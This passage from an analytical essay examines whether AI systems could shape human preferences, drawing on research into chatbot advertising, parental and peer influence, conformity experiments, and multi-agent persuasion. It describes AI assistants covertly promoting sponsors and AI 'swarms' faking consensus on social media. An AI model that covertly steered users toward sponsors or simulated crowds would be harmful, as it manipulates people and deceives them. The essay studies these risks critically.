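This kind of influence would be hard to detect from outside. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit that put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries, notes that the same request can produce different products each time. One odd recommendation therefore isn't evidence that somebody paid for it. An auditor would have to ask each question many times on the website that shoppers use, because the same model may answer differently when accessed through developer tools.

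Salvi and colleagues report that major AI companies are already experimenting with sponsored content, although some had earlier described advertising in chats as a "last resort". They cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. Recommendations of products and services made up only about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in the largest published measurement from 2025, but ChatGPT has so many conversations that this is still a large number. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* also cites research showing that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity shared consumer data with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics. This sharing could help companies target advertisements elsewhere, but it doesn't show that anyone pays to change a chatbot's answers.

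How much advertising in chatbots steers people probably depends on whether the model itself argues for the product. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, placing sponsored books first had little effect when their descriptions were neutral, but the effects were large when the model argued for the books. An advertisement beside an answer may be about as weak as other online advertising. A model that promotes a sponsor's product has much more influence, and labeling the recommendation as sponsored doesn't reliably remove that influence.

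Hayek's reply to Galbraith also relied on producers competing for the same buyer. A shopper who asks one assistant about everything hears about rival products only from that assistant, so its owner could have more control over her purchases than any single advertiser has had. It is less clear whether the owner would also control her tastes. If brand preferences grow partly from use, as the evidence from people who move suggests, she could come to prefer the brands the assistant steered her towards. Researchers could test this by having people shop with a persuasive assistant for several months, then giving them a neutral one with the same catalogue and prices and seeing whether they go back to their old brands.

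## What parents and schools can and cannot change in children

Parents have far more access to a child than any advertiser does. They choose her home, meals, school and bedtime, in most cases for about eighteen years. Kulveit thought parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants. The commenter who attacked his comparison inferred from the heritability of many traits that parents have very little control.

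Children resemble their parents, but the resemblance alone doesn't show whether parenting caused it. A talkative father may have a talkative daughter because of the genes he passed on, because he chatted with her every day, or both. Researchers study twins and adopted children to separate these explanations.

### How twin and adoption studies work

Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

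They divide the differences between people into three parts. Heritability, h², is the share that goes with genetic differences. The shared environment, c², covers the influences that make children who grow up in one home more alike, such as their parents' income or religion. Everything else goes into e². Identical twins have all of h² and c² in common, whereas fraternal twins have all of c² but only half of h²:

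rMZ = h² + c²

rDZ = h²/2 + c²

Here rMZ is the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins, where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means a perfect match, and rDZ is the correlation between fraternal (dizygotic) twins. Rearranging gives

h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.50 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.30. Then genes account for 40% of the differences between people (h² = 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40), the shared environment for 10% (c² = 2 × 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.10), and other causes for the remaining 50%.

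Adoption studies estimate the effect of the shared environment more directly. As *Personality Genomics* explains, if genetically unrelated children in the same adoptive home resemble each other, genes can't be the reason. In this example, the correlation between two such children should be 0.10.

The largest summary of twin research, which Polderman and colleagues published in 2015, covered almost 18,000 traits. *Missing compared to what?*, a critical review of research on genes and culture, reports that across all traits, genes accounted for an average of 49% of the variation and the shared environment for 17%. These estimates depend partly on the method. For cognitive traits, the formulas above gave 10% for the shared environment, while fitting a statistical model gave 18%.

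### What the percentages leave out

*Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* lists the assumptions behind these estimates: twins are typical of the population, fraternal twins share their environment as fully as identical twins do, genes and environment don't interact much, and people don't tend to have children with partners who resemble them.

When these assumptions fail, the estimates can be too high or too low. If people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and this accounts for 0.05 of the 0.50 correlation in the example, the true shares are 30% for genes and 15% for the shared environment. But if conservatives tend to marry conservatives, fraternal twins share more than half of the genes that matter for politics, and the formulas count some of that genetic resemblance as the effect of the home. Interactions between genes and upbringing are harder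 to detect. If strict parents calm some children and provoke others, depending on the child's genes, identical twins will react the same way and the effect of strictness will count as genetic.

The remaining half is often called the non-shared environment, and the commenter counted friends and advertising as part of it. It does include friends whom only one twin has, but it also includes random events in the body's development and measurement error. If measurement error accounts for a fifth of the variation in the test scores, then 20 of the 50 percentage points are not environmental. Removing that error would raise the genetic share from 40% to 50%, and the shared environment from 10% to 12.5%.

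Some of what parents do counts as part of the nonshared environment, the influences that make siblings differ. A mother who takes one twin to orchestra practice and the other to football may be making them less alike. A low estimate for the shared environment shows that growing up in the same home doesn't make siblings much more similar, but it doesn't show that their parents had no effect on them.

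Even 10% of the variance is a larger effect than it sounds, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the influences add up, the effects of different homes on the trait have a standard deviation equal to the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32 of the trait's own standard deviation. A child who moves from an average home to one that promotes the trait more than 98% of homes do would end up about 0.63 standard deviations higher on the trait, on average.

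Her new parents still couldn't be at all sure where she would end up, because children from homes with exactly the same effect would vary 95% as much as children in general. So the commenter is nearly right about control, at least for a trait like this one, even though parents can move the average by a fair amount.

### Temperament, politics and religion

The home seems to matter least for personality. *Nuanced HEXACO*, an analysis of a personality questionnaire in Croatia, Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom, estimated heritability separately for each question. The median heritability was between 25% and 33%, depending on the country, and the median estimate for the shared environment was zero in all four. Answers to single questions are noisy, which lowers both figures.

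But a twin study can estimate the effect of the shared home (c²) as zero even when the home has some effect. *The genetics of neuroticism* reports that twin studies put the heritability of personality at 47%, compared with 22% in family and adoption studies. One explanation is that some genes have an effect only in particular combinations, which identical twins always share and other relatives usually don't. Fraternal twins would then be less than half as alike as identical twins, and the formula for c² could give zero or even a negative number.

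The home matters more at the start of life. Austerberry, Mateen and colleagues (2022), in *Heritability of Psychological Traits and Developmental Milestones in Infancy*, combined 139 studies of almost 80,000 infant twins and found moderate to high estimates of the shared environment's influence across a range of traits and milestones. Those traits differ from the ones in adult questionnaires, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of parents' effect on a baby's temperament doesn't last.

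Political attitudes may follow a similar course. According to *Great minds think different*, parents can strongly influence their children's politics when the children are young, but this influence tends to fade after the children leave home, while heritability rises. This is likely because young adults can choose surroundings that suit them, according to *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation*. For example, a daughter who likes to argue may go along with her parents' quiet conservatism at fifteen, then join a protest group at twenty because her university has one.

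This doesn't hold for every political trait. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* compared German twins in three age groups. For authoritarianism, which involves deference to authority and convention, the genetic contribution was about the same in all three. The environment shared only by the twins had a negligible effect in adolescence but a larger one at older ages. This effect may have little to do with parents, because twins also influence each other and often have the same friends. The study compared different people at each age, so the groups may differ because of when they grew up.

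*It Runs in the Family*, a study of Swedish adoptees, gives stronger evidence that parents influence their children. It found that adoptive parents strongly influenced whether their children ran for political office, and says this is hard to reconcile with twin studies that find almost no effect of the shared environment. The two results may be easier to reconcile than the paper suggests. Suppose one home in a hundred contains a politician, and growing up there raises a child's chance of running for office from 1% to 3%. The chance triples, but these homes would explain well under 1% of the differences in who runs across the whole population, because so few children live in them.

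Religion is the clearest example of what parents can pass on. Genes don't make someone a Lutheran instead of a Catholic, and a child usually starts out in the church her parents take her to. Her parents have less influence over how much she cares about it. *NIDA-Drug Addiction Treatment Outcome Study (DATOS) Relapse as a Function of Spirituality/Religiosity* cites twin studies in which genes and individual experience each accounted for half of the differences in spirituality. The environment the twins shared accounted for none of those differences, but it did account for a significant part of the differences in church attendance.

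Children's attendance at religious services reflects habit and their parents' decisions as well as belief. *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God* notes that people whose parents attended services during their childhood tend to be more committed to religion as adults, but also that attendance often falls between adolescence and young adulthood. The link between parents' attendance and later commitment could be partly genetic. The fall in attendance is easier to interpret, since it comes when young people gain the freedom to decide for themselves whether to go.

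Language is an even simpler case. A baby born in Korea and adopted in Sweden grows up speaking Swedish. Her genes may affect her fluency, but they don't determine which language she learns.

There is less twin evidence on economic preferences. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a study of young adult twins, put the heritability of general risk-taking at 50%, close to its figures for media use (51%) and concern about the environment (53%). Risk-taking behaviour also depends on money and opportunity, so it isn't quite the same as a preference for risk. The best evidence on what adults can change about children's patience, meaning their willingness to wait for a larger reward, comes from a classroom experiment.

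### When parents try to change sexual orientation

Parents who send a child to "conversion therapy" usually know exactly what they want to change and have hired someone to help. The commenter cited these attempts as an example of failure and harm, and the medical evidence supports this. An American Psychological Association task force reviewed the research in 2009 and concluded that efforts to change sexual orientation are unlikely to succeed and involve some risk of harm, including depression and suicidal thoughts. The American Medical Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics also oppose such efforts.

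The task force found that some people learned to ignore their attractions or avoid acting on them. A person who still feels the same attraction but hides it has the same preference as before, though an outside observer might count the change in behaviour as success.

Rigorous studies of conversion therapy are scarce, and most of the participants were adults. Sexual orientation may also be unusually hard to change. So although the therapy's failure is good evidence that a determined parent can't change everything about a child, it is weak evidence about whether a parent could make a child more generous or patient.

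### Ninety-two hours with a student

*The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2018) directly tested generosity in children about eight years old from 590 families in Bonn and Cologne. The families had a low income, little education or a single parent. The researchers randomly chose 212 families and passed their addresses to Balu und Du ("Baloo and You"), a charity that provides children with volunteer mentors, mostly university students.

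A mentor and a child typically spend one afternoon a week together for up to a year, cooking, visiting a zoo or just talking. In this experiment, pairs met 23 times on average, for a total of about 92 hours, at a cost of about €1,000 per child. About a quarter of the children chosen to get a mentor never got one, but the researchers still counted them in the treatment group so that they were comparing randomly assigned groups.

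The researchers measured three things before and after. Children divided "stars", which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and a child they would never meet. They also said how much they trusted other people, and their mothers rated how considerate and helpful they were in everyday life.

Children offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the combined measure than the control group, enough to close the gap between them and children from better-off families. Two years after the programme ended, the difference was still 0.22 standard deviations, about four fifths of the original effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, a far smaller share of the effect persisted after a single conversation with an AI persuader, which suggests that long, friendly contact in childhood can have a more lasting effect than one argument with an adult.

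The combined measure covers more than preferences. Trust is mostly a belief about how other people behave, and a child who expects kindness may share more without caring more about others. Mothers, who knew whether their child had a mentor, reported the smallest change, which could have been due to chance. Children also gave away more stars, which is the best evidence of a changed preference because the toys were real and the other child was a stranger.

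The experiment's results are also what one would expect if children partly copy an adult they like. The mentors were on average more than a standard deviation more prosocial than the mothers, but about equally patient and equally willing to take risks. The children became more prosocial, but their patience and willingness to take risks didn't change. The increase was largest for children whose own mothers scored low on prosociality. Kosse and colleagues attribute roughly 40% of it to having a more prosocial role model and another 20% to more time spent on conversation, games and similar activities. These estimates rely on assumptions, since they didn't randomly assign how generous each mentor was.

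The mentors weren't deliberately steering the children. They didn't know what the researchers would measure, and nobody had told them to make the children generous. A mentor with an agenda might have had a larger effect, or the child might have noticed and stopped enjoying the afternoons.

### Lessons in patience

The patience lessons were meant to steer children, though only mildly. In *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, Alan and Ertac (2017) randomly assigned 37 state schools in Istanbul to receive the lessons in one of two periods or not at all. Teachers taught the lessons to children of about nine or ten for at least two hours a week over eight weeks.

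In one story, a girl called Zeynep wants a bicycle but keeps seeing nice things she could buy straight away. A time machine takes her to a future in which she saved up and another in which she didn't, and the class discusses how she would feel in each. The lessons didn't teach children that they should always wait. In another story, one of two twin sisters prefers not to wait and doesn't regret it.

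Researchers then gave the children real choices, such as two small gifts today or a larger number in a week. Children who had taken the lessons needed 0.82 fewer extra gifts to agree to wait, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. In later tests, children split five tokens between an earlier and a later date, and tokens for the later date earned interest. Up to a year after the lessons, when the choices were anonymous, children who had taken them put about 30% fewer tokens on the earlier date.

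Two to three years after the lessons, the researchers found about 63% of the children again in middle school, where they had new teachers and classmates. In choices that involved waiting two weeks, the effect was still 0.16 to 0.23 standard deviations. It lasted among children who did well at school and faded among the others. On a questionnaire about planning and self-control, the treated children didn't rate themselves differently, which makes it less likely that they were just saying what adults wanted to hear.

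The lessons also seem to have improved behaviour in class. Children who took them were about 10 percentage points less likely to get a low conduct grade. But their own teachers gave these grades, and may have graded them more generously after teaching them to think ahead.

Alan and Ertac don't claim to have changed the children's underlying time preferences. A boy who pictures next week's toys more vividly may be better at guessing how much he'll enjoy them, which is a change in belief. Or he may have come to like the idea of being patient, which is closer to a change in meta-preference. The children's attitude to risk stayed the same, so the lessons didn't just make them generally bolder or more cautious.

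A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation is a worthwhile result for eight weeks of lessons, but a parent might not notice it in one child from day to day.

### New politics textbooks in China

The Chinese government has tried to shape the political attitudes of a generation. Between 2004 and 2010 it introduced a new high school curriculum, province by province, with the stated aim of giving students a "correct worldview". In each province, students who started high school the year before the change used the old politics textbook, and those who started a year later used the new one.

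In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this timing to estimate the effect of the new books. They surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University in 2013 and compared those who had used different books, adjusting for province and year of entry. About 94% picked out the cover of the book they should have used.

Students who had studied the new curriculum trusted government officials more, thought bribery was less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These differences were about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general was no higher, so the curriculum hadn't made them more trusting overall. The effects were about as large for the oldest students, who had left school almost four years earlier, as for the youngest.

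The government failed to get some of the changes it wanted. The new books were supposed to increase concern for the environment, but students' attitudes moved slightly the other way, though this could be due to chance. Changes in national identity were also too small to distinguish from zero. The students were less likely to invest in stocks and bonds, but their political activity hardly changed, perhaps because they had few opportunities to take part in politics.

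The median persuasion rate across all the questions was 8%. That is modest, given that the government wrote the textbook, trained the teachers, set the direction of the exam that decides who goes to university, and had three years. In a country the size of China, though, 8% still amounts to a great many people.

Many of the changes were in beliefs. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who had used the new one knew more about local elections. Someone who learns that villages elect their heads may reasonably decide that the country is more democratic than she thought. Students' scepticism about markets could reflect a change in their values, or only in what they expected markets to do.

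Peking University admits some of the country's best students, so students elsewhere may react differently. Those surveyed may also have hesitated to criticise the government, although 65% reported low trust in local government. Fear could explain the result only if students who had the new textbook were more afraid than those who did not.

### What heritability can't rule out

The Chinese case also shows that twin studies can miss an influence shared by all the children studied. Within a single year group in one province, twins would normally have used the same textbook as all their classmates, so a twin study of that group could not have detected the textbook's effect.

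The same is true of language. In a town where every family speaks Polish, children speak it because of the people who brought them up, even though there are no differences in language for the home to explain.

Heritability describes what causes the differences among people living in a particular range of environments at a particular time. Suppose patience is 40% heritable, and a new kind of lesson makes every child more patient by exactly two standard deviations. The differences between the children stay the same, so heritability is still 40%, even though the least patient child in a typical class might now be about as patient as the average child in that class was before. If the lesson worked better for some children than others, heritability could rise or fall, but that change wouldn't show how far the average had moved.

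The commenter's inference from heritability that parents have little influence therefore holds only for the kinds of parenting that already exist. From heritability we can estimate roughly what would happen if a child had grown up with different parents, most of whom send their children to school, feed them regularly and let them choose some of their own friends. We can learn little from it about the effects of something no parents now do. AI companions and assistants are also new, and hardly any of the adults in past twin studies grew up with them.

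The genetic evidence therefore doesn't count against Kulveit's claim, but it doesn't support it either. A new influence could be much stronger than any existing one, or it could be another that children mostly ignore, and only measuring its effect would show which.

### How far the comparison holds

Parents can certainly change much of what a five-year-old wants on a given afternoon. They can also give her a language, a religion to start from and a set of habits, some of which will last. The evidence that they can choose her adult temperament is very weak, and their influence on her politics may shrink once she leaves home.

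It's also unclear how much of parents' influence comes from being more capable than the child, which is the part that matters for AGI. Parents control the child's surroundings too. They don't have to talk her out of eating sweets for breakfast if there are none in the house. Children catch up with their parents in ability and escape their control at about the same time, so family life alone can't show which mattered more.

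In one experiment, mentors were much more able and experienced than the children but controlled only one afternoon a week, and their effect still lasted for years. In another, the Chinese government controlled what students had to study but had no personal relationship with them, and its effect was somewhat smaller. The experiments measured different outcomes in different countries, so they don't show that friendship works better than control, but they suggest that a capable and well-liked agent can change a child somewhat without controlling her life.

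Parents also work under limits that another agent might not have. Most of them love the child and will stop pushing when she is miserable. They have jobs, other children and a need for sleep, so they can't try fifty approaches to see which works best. The law forbids many of the harsher methods. An AI system might have endless time and no affection, so it might succeed where ordinary parents fail. But removing the limits doesn't guarantee success. Conversion therapy, for example, failed and harmed the children whose parents turned to it.

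Today's chatbots are weaker than parents in one important respect, because they don't decide where their users live, what they eat or whom they meet. An assistant that chose someone's news, shopping and social plans would come closer to a parent's power over a child's surroundings, even if it were no more intelligent than the chatbots in the experiments.

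## Peers, crowds and artificial peers

Part of the objection to Kulveit was that children like what their friends like. Friends don't control a child's home or bedtime, and they aren't much more capable than the child is. If they can still change what the child wants, influence doesn't depend only on ability, and an AI system might gain influence by acting like a friend or a crowd of friends.

Suppose Nina, who is twelve, takes up skateboarding after three of her friends do. She may have learned from them that it's fun and less dangerous than it looks, which economists call social learning. She may want their approval. Or she may enjoy skating more when she can do it with her friends. Economists call this extra value social utility.

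Her later behavior can help distinguish these explanations. If she learned that skating is fun, she'll carry on when her friends switch to tennis. If she wanted approval, she'll lose interest when nobody is watching. If she enjoyed the company, she'll stop when her friends do, although she was never pretending to like skating. None of these explanations requires a change in what she values, but a year of skating could give her a taste for it that she wouldn't otherwise have had.

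### Why friends are alike

In a hypothetical school, half the pupils like skating, and pupils choose friends who share their taste 80% of the time. Then 80% of pairs of friends will match even if nobody has influenced anybody. Friends also share surroundings, so a whole group may take up skating at once if the town opens a skate park next to the school. And when friends do influence each other, their shared taste doesn't show who changed.

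Researchers can follow pupils over time to see whether they were alike before they became friends. According to Telzer, Jorgensen and colleagues, many such studies find both selection and influence. Adolescents befriend others who take similar risks, and those who think their peers take health risks are more likely to take them later. This second link may not be entirely due to influence, because a boy who is already curious about smoking may notice more smokers.

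Random assignment prevents pupils from choosing peers who are already like them. If the school paired pupils at random, about half of the pairs would match at first. If 60% matched a year later, something that happened after the pairing must have caused the extra 10 percentage points.

Dartmouth College in New Hampshire assigns first-year students to rooms at random, and in 2001 the economist Bruce Sacerdote used this to study 1,589 of them. His paper, *Peer Effects with Random Assignment*, reports that roommates affected each other's grades and whether they joined social groups such as fraternities, but not their choice of major.

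Grades aren't a preference, and a student may join a fraternity mainly to stay with his friends. His choice of major is probably a better sign of his interests, so the lack of an effect there suggests that living with someone doesn't easily change deeper interests.

But random assignment doesn't remove the effects of shared surroundings. Sacerdote found that roommates' behaviour after they arrived mattered more than the knowledge and skills they brought. A broken heater could lower both roommates' grades during the year without changing their earlier school records. The effect on grades appeared within rooms but not across whole dormitories. This is evidence against a noisy building as the explanation, but a bad room could still explain it.

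### What a friend wants and what a friend owns

Someone who buys shares that a friend has bought may have concluded that they are a good investment, or may want to own what the friend owns. An observer usually can't tell these motives apart, because the friend both wanted the shares and got them. Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues separated the two motives in an experiment with clients of a financial brokerage (*Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*, 2014).

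When one member of a pair of friends chose to buy an asset, a lottery decided whether the purchase went through. Some of the other members then learned that their friend had wanted the asset but hadn't got it, which told them about the friend's judgement without giving the friend an asset to share. Others learned that their friend had wanted the asset and now owned it, and a control group learned nothing about the friend's choice.

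The researchers estimated the effect of learning by comparing people whose friend had lost the lottery with the control group. They estimated the effect of ownership by comparing people whose friend had won with those whose friend had lost. Learning and ownership each made people more likely to buy.

These investors spent real money, so they weren't just being polite. Those who learned from a friend changed their beliefs about the asset, whereas the effect of a friend's owning it is closer to a change in what people want. But that effect also fits Becker and Murphy's account of advertising, in which one thing makes another more valuable while tastes stay fixed. On that account, an investor might always have liked owning what his friends own.

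### Saying what the group says

In 1951, Solomon Asch designed the best-known test of the wish for approval. He put a male student in a group whose other members were secretly working for the experimenter, and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The student answered second to last, and in 12 of 18 rounds the others all gave the same wrong answer.

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) reports that students went along with the group in 32% of these rounds. A quarter of them never did, so the rest went along about 43% of the time on average.

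Much of this conformity seems to have been public agreement with answers people didn't believe. In later versions, participants who wrote their answers privately tended to resist the group. A single dissenter also made people much less likely to conform, even if the dissenter gave a different wrong answer. Some participants may also have treated the others' answers as evidence, since conformity rose when the lines were closer in length, which made the right answer harder to see.

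Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 such studies from 17 countries. Conformity in the United States had fallen since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries where people put more weight on the group than on the individual. Participants in a 2019 study in Bosnia and Herzegovina still followed the majority 35.4% of the time, according to FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, a record of attempts to repeat the experiment.

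*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) found that people judging the length of lines had an error rate of 33% when a group gave wrong answers. The rate fell to 25% when participants had money at stake, so some people went along with the group only when it cost them nothing. The study also found a conformity rate of 38% for political opinions, which have no correct answer. This result is more relevant to preferences than the line judgments are, but someone may agree with a group about taxes without changing their own view.

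### Popular songs

A crowd can affect what people choose even when they are alone at a computer and have little reason to seek its approval. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 participants could download songs they didn't know. Some saw only the songs, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each one. The researchers divided this second set of people into groups, each with its own download counts, so a song could become popular in one group but not in another.

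When the researchers strengthened the influence of other people's choices, the gap between hits and failures grew and the hits became harder to predict. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the best songs rarely did poorly.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, then showed false counts that reversed the songs' popularity, so that the least popular looked like the most popular, and watched what 12,207 new participants did. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the false ranking didn't become real for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

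Whoever controls the download counter can thus decide which of many middling songs succeeds, but will find it harder to make an excellent one fail. The songs' fans may not have acquired new tastes, however. With limited time, people may listen first to whatever others have downloaded, and they can't come to like a song they never hear. The researchers would have learned more about tastes by playing everyone the same songs afterwards, without download counts, and asking how much they liked them.

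### Growing out of it

The psychologist Laurence Steinberg developed a questionnaire to measure how well people resist their friends' influence. According to the Pathways Study's *Resistance to Peer Influence*, each item describes two kinds of people, such as those who go along with their friends to keep them happy and those who refuse even if it makes their friends unhappy, and respondents choose the kind they are more like.

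In 2007, Steinberg and Kathryn Monahan combined the answers of more than 3,600 people aged 10 to 30. Resistance to peer influence rose steadily between ages 14 and 18, with little sign of growth before or after. Earlier research had suggested that susceptibility peaks at about 14, but most of those studies measured responses to pressure to misbehave, so their results also reflected how willing people were to misbehave. A later survey of 464 people aged 10 to 18 also found that resistance increased during adolescence.

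Since these are self-reports, part of the rise could come from older teenagers liking to think of themselves as independent. The questionnaire is also mostly about approval, and an eighteen-year-old who would never smoke to please her friends may still get her politics and taste in music from them.

### Do peers matter more than parents?

Judith Rich Harris, an American writer of psychology textbooks, argued in a 1995 article and a 1998 book, *The Nurture Assumption*, that children learn separately how to behave in each setting, and that what they learn at home mostly stays there. Outside the home, she argued, they identify with a group of other children and take on its norms, which shape their adult personalities. One of her best examples is that immigrants' children usually end up with their classmates' accent rather than their parents'. She also relied on twin studies, which find that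 a shared home does little to make siblings' personalities alike.

Steinberg and four other psychologists, led by Andrew Collins, answered her in a 2000 article. They pointed to experiments in which training the parents changed the children's behavior. They also argued that parents influence which friends a child has by choosing where to live and supervising the child. They added that the same parenting can affect two children differently, which twin studies can miss.

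The twin evidence supports Harris less than it seems. Twins are the same age, usually attend the same school and often have the same friends. If a peer group gave its members similar personalities, it would make twins more alike, and researchers would count that as an effect of shared environment. The estimated effect of shared environment on adult personality is close to zero, which counts against this kind of peer influence almost as much as against parental influence.

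Harris answered that groups also make their members differ from one another, so that one twin becomes the leader and the other the clown. That may happen, but its effects are hard to separate from those of chance events in each twin's development.

Harris's case for peer influence is strong for accent and slang, and fairly good for clothes and music. It is weak for temperament, where nobody has shown that peers account for what parents don't. The Dartmouth results also suggest that peers have limited influence, although those students were already adults. Harris was probably right that psychologists had overestimated parents' influence, but that doesn't mean peers have the influence once attributed to parents.

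Even if she was right about everything, a playground isn't much like an agent that steers people. The children influence one another without any of them deciding where the group will go. Software that could pass as one member of the group, or as most of it, could follow somebody's plan.

### Robots at the table

Vollmer and colleagues repeated Asch's experiment with robots. Sixty adults judged the lengths of lines alone, with three people who sometimes gave wrong answers, or with three small humanoid robots that did the same. The human group made participants much less accurate in the rounds where it was wrong, and 83% of the participants' mistakes matched the group's answer. The robots had no detectable effect.

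The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, either alone or with the robots. The children were less accurate with the robots, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong, so they weren't simply distracted. In those rounds, 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer.

The children weren't tested with a group of human peers, because it's difficult to get several children to act convincingly as fellow participants. The experiment therefore can't show whether robots influence a child as much as her classmates do. The children may also have assumed that the adult in charge trusted the robots. They gave their answers aloud, so they may have known the right answer but not said it.

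The adults' resistance may not extend to harder questions. *More Isn't Always Better*, a 2026 paper on advice from several AI systems, reviews earlier work in which people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks but followed robots more when unsure, for example when judging someone's emotions. Chatbots can now also hold a conversation, which the robots of 2018 couldn't do.

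### Several AI agents against one person

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had about 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Every participant knew the agents were AI. The arguments were the same whether one agent gave them all or several took turns, so any difference between conditions should have come from the number of speakers.

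When the agents disagreed with participants, three agents moved them half a point towards the agents' view on a 6-point scale, whereas people who faced one agent moved slightly away from it. Three agents were also more persuasive than one about video games, but not about self-driving cars. Five agents were not clearly more persuasive than one. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents felt coercive, which made some people hold more firmly to their own views.

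People felt more pressure from larger groups of AI agents. Of those with one agent, 3% said they had felt pressure to agree, compared with 12% of those with three and 20% of those with five. One participant compared five agents to a school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". But people with more agents didn't report relying more on the agents' information, perhaps because they saw the agents as one system repeating itself.

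Each group had about 30 people, so a larger study could easily produce different results. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the others, and younger people in that group reported more pressure, so age may explain some of the difference.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, had 127 adults discuss one question of fact and one of values with three AI agents. In one condition, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In another, only one did. In the third, one agent disagreed at first and the other two later joined it.

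On factual questions, participants changed their opinions soonest and most when all the agents disagreed with them. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, Lee and Lee (2026) report that opinions moved about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations more than in the gradual condition. That figure includes movement away from the agents as well as towards them. On value questions, opinions moved less, and the number of agents who disagreed made little difference.

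Unlike Song and colleagues, Lee and Lee didn't hold the arguments constant. Three opponents can make more points than one, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments the number of claims correlated closely with persuasion. The larger shift on factual questions may therefore have come from the extra points as well as the agents' agreement.

Participants also thought about why the agents agreed. Some who found them repetitive or scripted inferred that they were coordinating, and held their own view more firmly. Others dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and listened to the one that disagreed. Too much agreement can therefore undermine an attempt to steer people by making them suspect coordination.

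A group may influence people more when they only watch it than when it addresses them directly. A 2025 paper, *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, describes an earlier experiment in which liking for a topic changed more among people who watched a robot persuade another agent than among people the robot persuaded directly. Liking a topic is closer to a preference than a judgement about a line is, but the measure doesn't show whether the change lasted.

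### Faking a crowd

In January 2026, 22 researchers warned in *Science* that AI could produce fake crowds on social media. Their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), argues that language models can now run many accounts that coordinate with one another while each writes like a different person. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to spot because they often posted copies of the same message. The new accounts could join a community, adapt to how its members talk and make a view look much more popular than it is. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* calls this illusion of wide agreement "synthetic consensus" and describes it as the main danger because it can change opinions and norms.

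The article is a forecast, but researchers have measured some of the steps it relies on. Salganik and Watts showed that false popularity can change which songs people download, and the experiments with groups of agents showed that several AI agents can sometimes sway people more than one agent making the same case. None of these experiments tested whether a hidden network of AI accounts can change what an online community values, or whether such a change would last.

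The laboratory results could understate the danger because participants usually knew they were talking to AI. In Vollmer and colleagues' study, adults went along with humans but not robots, and people who mistake an AI account for a human may respond as if it were one. An AI account could also change whom people listen to. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, a 2025 experiment on factual beliefs, 70.2% of participants who could follow an accurate bot did so at least once. Participants also tended to follow people whose views were closer to the bot's. A dishonest bot might attract followers in the same way, though the experiment didn't test one.

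But a fake crowd would face conditions that weaken conformity. Forum readers can form their views in private, and they will often find at least one person who disagrees with the majority. Fake accounts also need an audience, which the China-linked networks in the 2026 midterms mostly failed to find, although any that escaped detection may have done better.

A field test would have to deceive people. Lee and Lee mention a persuasion experiment that used undisclosed AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The researchers withdrew it after a public backlash.

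*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes a network of 25 positions that humans, AI systems or a mixture of both can fill. Volunteers state a view, read what their neighbours wrote and revise their answer, without knowing which neighbours are AI. By varying the number of AI neighbours, researchers could measure how much people spread an opinion among themselves after an AI introduces it. The experiments with separate social media users couldn't measure this.

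## How settled adult preferences are, and what helps people resist

Ten months after participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest talked to an AI persuader, about six sevenths of the change in their opinions had disappeared. Perhaps they had settled opinions that the AI shifted only temporarily. Or perhaps they had no fixed opinion and formed an answer each time from whatever was on their minds, which on the day of the conversation was the AI's argument. An agent would have to keep persuading people with settled opinions in order to steer them, but it would only need to reach people without fixed opinions shortly before they chose.

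### Three interviews with the same person

It takes at least three interviews to show whether a change of opinion lasts. Suppose Marta rates her support for bus lanes at 60 in 2008 and at 40 in 2010. If she changed her mind and the change lasts, the best guess for 2012 is 40, and her 2008 answer doesn't improve that guess. If she has a settled view and both answers were temporary departures from it, the best guess is 50, the average of the two, because both answers are equally informative.

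Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this into a test:

third answer ≈ α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

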